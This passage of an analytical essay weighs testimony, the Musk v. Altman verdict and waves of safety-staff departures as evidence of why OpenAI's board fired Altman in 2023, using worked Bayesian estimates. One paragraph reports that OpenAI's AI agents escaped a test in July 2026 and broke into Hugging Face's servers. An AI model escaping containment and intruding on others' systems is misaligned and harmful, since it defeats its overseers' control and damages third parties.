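| Delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
| Saying that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features | Yes | Yes |
| Not disclosing a GPT-4 test in India without safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Not telling the directors before ChatGPT's release | Yes | Not directly |
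| Misreporting McCauley's view of whether Toner should leave | Yes | No |
| Saying that lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six incidents concerned safety and five concerned honesty or disclosure. These counts are of limited use because the lawyer chose the incidents and McCauley mostly just said yes. A different lawyer could have asked about the start-up fund and the campaign donation and made the firing look like a dispute over money. McCauley's answers show that safety incidents were among the directors' reasons, at least as she remembers them, but not how much each one mattered.

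The delay in adding a safety expert to the board looks most like a disagreement about safety itself. The directors had considered several researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer's suggestion that Altman had dragged his feet and testified that he had contributed to the deadlock. She recalled that he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background". McCauley was more guarded about this incident than about the others, saying that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". Altman could have favoured commercial experience simply because OpenAI was growing quickly and had lost directors with business backgrounds.

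Jurors saw parts of both depositions in May 2026. Toner said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and although this did not surprise her, she took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She attributed the vote to fire him to a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

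McCauley's account was similar. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reported that McCauley had voted to remove Altman over concerns that his deceptions fostered a "toxic culture of lying." She and Toner had used that phrase in The Economist two years earlier.

Their examples shifted towards safety just after Leike's thread, but their main complaint hardly changed. From November 2023 to the trial, they said that Altman misled the directors and made it difficult to supervise him. They cited safety as one of the subjects on which he had misled them, and neither woman has said that the directors fired him to slow OpenAI down.

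The directors had reason to say little at first because lawyers had advised the board to keep its public announcement short. This explains the timing more simply than the possibility that the departures led them to reinterpret their votes. Toner's request for documentation in December 2022 also shows that at least one of the safety complaints was real and predated the firing. The directors are more likely to have changed how much weight they give that complaint relative to Altman's financial interests or his campaign against Toner, but the published records do not show that weight.

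Both women have reason to defend their votes, and after May 2024 worry about safety was a more sympathetic defence than a quarrel over trust. Toner works mostly on catastrophic risks from AI, so she may also think of safety examples first. Musk's lawyers offered her deposition to the jury and had a strong reason to choose passages that made Altman look dishonest and careless. Still, the answer "no one single cause" was not especially convenient for the lawyers, and it did not mention safety.

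Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 until early 2023, supports part of their account. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about learning of ChatGPT only after its release. If so, the complaint went beyond the directors who fired Altman. Zilis has four children with Musk, which gives her an interest in his case, and she had left the board well before the vote. After the firing, she sent Altman a message of support saying she had no idea what was going on.

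### Murati's complaints about Altman

Mira Murati, who had given Sutskever most of his evidence, described complaints that had little to do with safety. In a deposition played at the trial, she said her criticism was "completely management related". By Peters's account, she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and "not undermine my ability to do my job". She complained that he told different people opposite things, and said he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times. She said the problems continued after his return, with Altman avoiding or delaying controversial decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear.

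The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerned both honesty and safety. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted the model from safety review, but Jason Kwon, the general counsel, replied to her on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati testified that she sent the model through review anyway, although according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Toner's testimony, OpenAI released it without a review.

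In 2023 Murati reportedly described her doubts about Altman differently. According to Fortune, citing an article by the journalist Karen Hao, she told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Hao published the remark two years later, so it depends on somebody's memory or notes. The remark does not necessarily contradict Murati's testimony, because a person who thinks her boss is a chaotic manager may reasonably not want him in charge of a dangerous technology. Sutskever seems to have reasoned in much the same way.

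Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI, and could benefit if people believe that Altman is untrustworthy. She has less reason to make OpenAI's treatment of safety look bad, because she was one of its most senior executives. Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to her about the Superalignment team's computing power, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She might therefore prefer to call her dispute with Altman a management problem, though that description may also be accurate.

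Her testimony matters because the directors relied on her evidence, but she did not vote on the firing and criticised how they carried it out. Even if her complaint was about management, the directors could have treated it as a safety problem, because one of her examples was what Altman had told her about a safety review.

Altman's testimony added little about the directors' motives. According to Quartz (2026), he called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the board gave him little justification beyond saying that he had not been forthcoming. He had an interest in making the decision look baseless, but employees and executives also complained at the time that the directors would not explain it.

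### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disregarded its finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the claims was a question of fact.

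The jurors found that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, barred Musk's claims that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury therefore did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him.

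Nobody asked the jury to decide why the directors had fired Altman. Gonzalez Rogers had also limited what jurors could hear about the dangers of AI. She ruled that Russell, an expert called by Musk's side, could not discuss catastrophe or human extinction, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

The verdict neither confirms nor refutes the directors' accusations against Altman. Before the trial, the judge had said the case was partly about whether a jury would believe the witnesses. But the jurors found that Musk had missed the deadline, so they never had to say whether they believed Toner, McCauley, Murati or Altman about the events of 2023.

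## How much do the departures themselves shift the odds?

Without the memos and the testimony, the 2024 departures are weak evidence that the firing had something to do with safety. Several things could have driven safety staff out that year even if no director had been thinking about safety in November 2023. If Musk had never sued OpenAI, the departures would still be a large part of the evidence for a connection.

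### Why else might people have left?

A conflict over safety may have been under way before the firing. If so, we would expect safety staff to complain about events before November 2023, as Leike and Kokotajlo did. This explanation would support the motive claim only if the directors knew and cared about the conflict.

The aftermath explanation fits the timing better. Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, and his team then broke up. In April 2024 OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom The Decoder, citing The Information, described as an ally of Sutskever. If people left or were fired because they had been on the losing side, their departures are weak evidence of what the dispute was about.

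Commercial growth after ChatGPT could have had a similar effect without any firing. TechBriefly (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who led work on the reasoning model o1, left in January 2026 to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025, complaining of a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and informally promoting the company. Neither man was a safety researcher, and both left more than a year after Leike. Their exits don't explain his, but they show that a shift towards products can push out researchers of many kinds.

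Some people had better openings elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Peter Deng, the vice president of consumer product, had left at about the same time as John Schulman, and that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained. A product executive is unlikely to quit over the neglect of long-term safety research. Schulman chose Anthropic partly to work "alongside people deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in", according to Data Center Dynamics.

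Job openings elsewhere also affect how many unhappy people leave. Unhappy safety researchers had fewer places to go in 2020, and one group of them founded Anthropic. By 2024 Anthropic was large and hiring, so the same discontent would probably have led more people to leave than in 2020, even if nothing at OpenAI had got worse.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
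|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conflict older than the firing | Complaints about events before November 2023 | Leike's "past years"; Kokotajlo's early doubts | Schulman's defence of the leadership |
| Aftermath explanation | Exits after Altman's return, mostly around Sutskever, that later tail off | The end of the Superalignment team | Safety leaders still leaving in 2026 |
| Commercial growth | Long-term researchers leave whether or not they work on safety | Tworek; Cunningham | Deng, who ran products |
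| Better openings | People leave from every department, with few complaints | Schulman; Weng | Leike's thread |

All four explanations could be true of the same person. Leike may have been unhappy for years, lost his best advocate when the firing failed, watched the company put more resources into its products, and then found a job at Anthropic.

### A worked example

Suppose that before anyone left, a reader gave the motive claim a 40% chance of being true. That would have been reasonable in early 2024, when anonymous sources had blamed a dispute over safety but Shear and WilmerHale had denied it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

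The reader then learns that both leaders of the Superalignment team and many other safety staff have left. Suppose such a wave of exits was 80% likely if safety was among the directors' reasons and 20% likely if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so by Bayes' rule the odds that safety was among the reasons would rise from 0.67 to 2.67, and the probability from 40% to about 73%.

But the 20% is hard to defend. It implies that if the directors had tried to remove Altman for a reason unrelated to safety and failed, OpenAI would probably have kept its safety staff. Yet the chief scientist would still have voted to remove Altman and lost, and his team would still have depended on executives he had tried to overrule. If the failed firing made the exits 60% likely even when safety was not a reason for it, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the probability rises only to about 47%.

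The failed firing would also have led people to leave if safety *was* a reason, so perhaps the 80% should be higher too. Raising it to 90% makes the result exactly 50%. The result depends much more on how likely the exits were if safety wasn't a reason.

A reader might object that many people left and that each exit should count. Goldman's August 2024 list has eight names besides Sutskever and Leike. Multiplying the odds by 1.33 for each of the eight increases them about 10 times and raises the probability from 40% to 87%, so evidence that barely moved the probability when counted once appears to nearly settle the question.

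The eight exits are not independent evidence. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated, and he was probably right, but the researchers could still have been reacting to the same thing. Suppose the chance that safety staff and OpenAI's leaders were on bad terms in 2024 was 80% if the motive claim is true and 60% if it is false. Suppose also that each researcher had a 50% chance of leaving if relations were bad and a 10% chance if they were good. One exit then raises the probability of the motive claim from 40% to 45%, and all eight raise it to 47%. More exits would leave it at about 47%, because they could only show that relations were bad, which might well have been the case even if the motive claim is false.

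| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Exits 80% likely if safety was a reason, 20% if not | 4 | 73% |
| Exits 80% likely if safety was a reason, 60% if not | 1.33 | 47% |
| Exits 90% likely if safety was a reason, 60% if not | 1.5 | 50% |
| Eight exits, wrongly counted as independent | About 10 | 87% |
| Eight exits with a shared cause | 1.33 | 47% |

Counting exits one at a time also leaves out the people who stayed. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the 30 AGI safety staff were still at OpenAI in August 2024. If each exit was 80% likely under the motive claim and 60% likely otherwise, then each decision to stay was 20% likely under the claim and 40% likely otherwise. Each person who stayed therefore halves the odds of the claim, and sixteen halvings would bring the 87% down to about 0.01%. Both figures are absurd because both treat each person's decision as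 independent evidence.

### The exits that led to Anthropic

The 60% figure is a guess about how likely OpenAI is to lose safety staff for reasons unrelated to the directors' motives. We can check it against departures that did not follow a failed firing. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other colleagues. Their departure is the best comparison available because the board had not yet tried to remove Altman.

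When Amodei left, both sides were friendly in public. OpenAI (2020) announced that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Amodei told staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. In July 2023, four months before the firing, he discussed the concerns that had led him to leave in an interview that Fortune (2023) published that September. In 2025 he was blunter. Speaking of the safety of AI systems and the ways that people and governments might use them, he said that he and his co-founders "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

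Amodei changed the emphasis again in June 2026. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said that there had been disagreements over safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that he had left because of dishonesty and a lack of trust. His sister, however, told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that Anthropic's founders had been "running towards something versus running away from something".

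A Wall Street Journal account, which To Vima republished in 2026, adds less dignified reasons for Amodei's departure. Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were to meet Barack Obama without him. He and his sister fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. He also wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell AI products with companies that work for the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% the first and 75% the second. There was a real disagreement about priorities, but also a struggle over power and credit.

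These accounts could all be accurate, since people leave jobs for several reasons and mention different ones at different times. But on its own, the 2020 announcement suggests an amicable split over products, while the 2026 interview suggests a quarrel about honesty. Amodei also runs OpenAI's main rival, which advertises itself as the safer company, so he has a commercial reason to dwell on OpenAI's faults. Most of those who left in 2024 have made only one or two statements, which may not fully explain why they left.

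The 2020 exits show that OpenAI could lose a group of safety-minded researchers without a boardroom crisis. That makes the 2024 exits less surprising if the motive claim is false. Raising the probability of those exits under a false claim from 60% to 70% in the worked example reduces the final probability of the motive claim from 47% to 43%.

### The closures and dismissals of 2026

OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 is weak evidence of how the company treats research on controlling superintelligence. Some outlets called the team Superalignment's successor, but its purpose was to "communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees", according to a TechCrunch report that Ftrain quotes. Platformer reported that it had only seven members. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* called the closure a routine reorganisation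 and said that the staff were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but could not say where.

Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, resigned that July, and within days the public learned that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics again argued for a separate safety team. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, and thought that a young industry might still be working out where safety checks belong. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which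 assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

The dismissals of October 2026 look more like a conflict over safety, though the two sides disagree about almost everything. OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it.

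OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports the reasons the other two say OpenAI gave them. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said she was told that she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and any foul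 play in their dealings with METR.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might protect for ordinary security reasons. It also quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at LawAI, who knew of no law that protects employees for disclosing information to a private safety group, though that does not settle the reason for the dismissals.

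OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". Like WilmerHale's explanation of Altman's firing, that phrase leaves out what the broken trust was about. Anyone who thinks "trust" was a cover for safety concerns in one case and a complete explanation in the other needs a reason to treat the cases differently. The public evidence makes it hard to tell which it was in either case.

### What it means that no board had acted

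Safety staff left OpenAI in 2020, and others left or lost their jobs in 2026, although directors had not just tried to remove the chief executive in either case. So a wave of safety departures is not a distinctive sign that a board has acted over safety. OpenAI seems to lose safety staff fairly regularly, and the 2024 wave may have been unusually large.

The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for this than those of 2020 because they came after the failed firing. On the aftermath explanation, safety staff could still have been suffering from the loss of directors who might have protected them. But by October 2026 nearly three years had passed, and OpenAI had replaced much of its safety leadership. Shorter release cycles and a serious security incident are more immediate explanations. Chen told WIRED, as quoted by Gizmodo, that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and had bigger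 problems coordinating its safety work than ever.

### Do repeated exits show that the directors knew?

Defenders of the rereading have a good reply. If safety-minded people keep leaving OpenAI, in different years and under different managers, the company probably has a lasting dispute over its priorities. That dispute would have existed in 2023, and directors who had served for years would probably have known about it. On this view, the other exits make the 2024 departures less distinctive but the motive claim more plausible.

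The history from before 2023 supports the reply quite well. According to To Vima, Amodei considered quitting in 2017, when Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board about promoting Amodei and said Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Some months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was a director at the time. D'Angelo and McCauley were also directors and almost certainly knew about the quarrel, though they may have seen it as a clash of personalities. Toner joined the board in 2021, after Amodei had left.

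We can estimate how much this reply matters by splitting the 40% into two parts. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the directors knew of a serious dispute over safety, and a 50% chance that it was among their reasons if they knew, which multiply to 40%. If the repeated exits raise the first figure to 95%, the motive claim rises to about 48%. Even if they make it certain that the directors knew, the motive claim rises only to 50%. The exits give us no reason to change the second figure, because directors can know about a dispute for years without acting on it.

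D'Angelo and McCauley may have done that. They were on the board when Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left, and the board did not remove Altman then. It had more members at the time, so anyone who wanted to remove him may have lacked the votes. But a dispute that had lasted since at least 2020 can't by itself explain why the directors fired Altman in November 2023.
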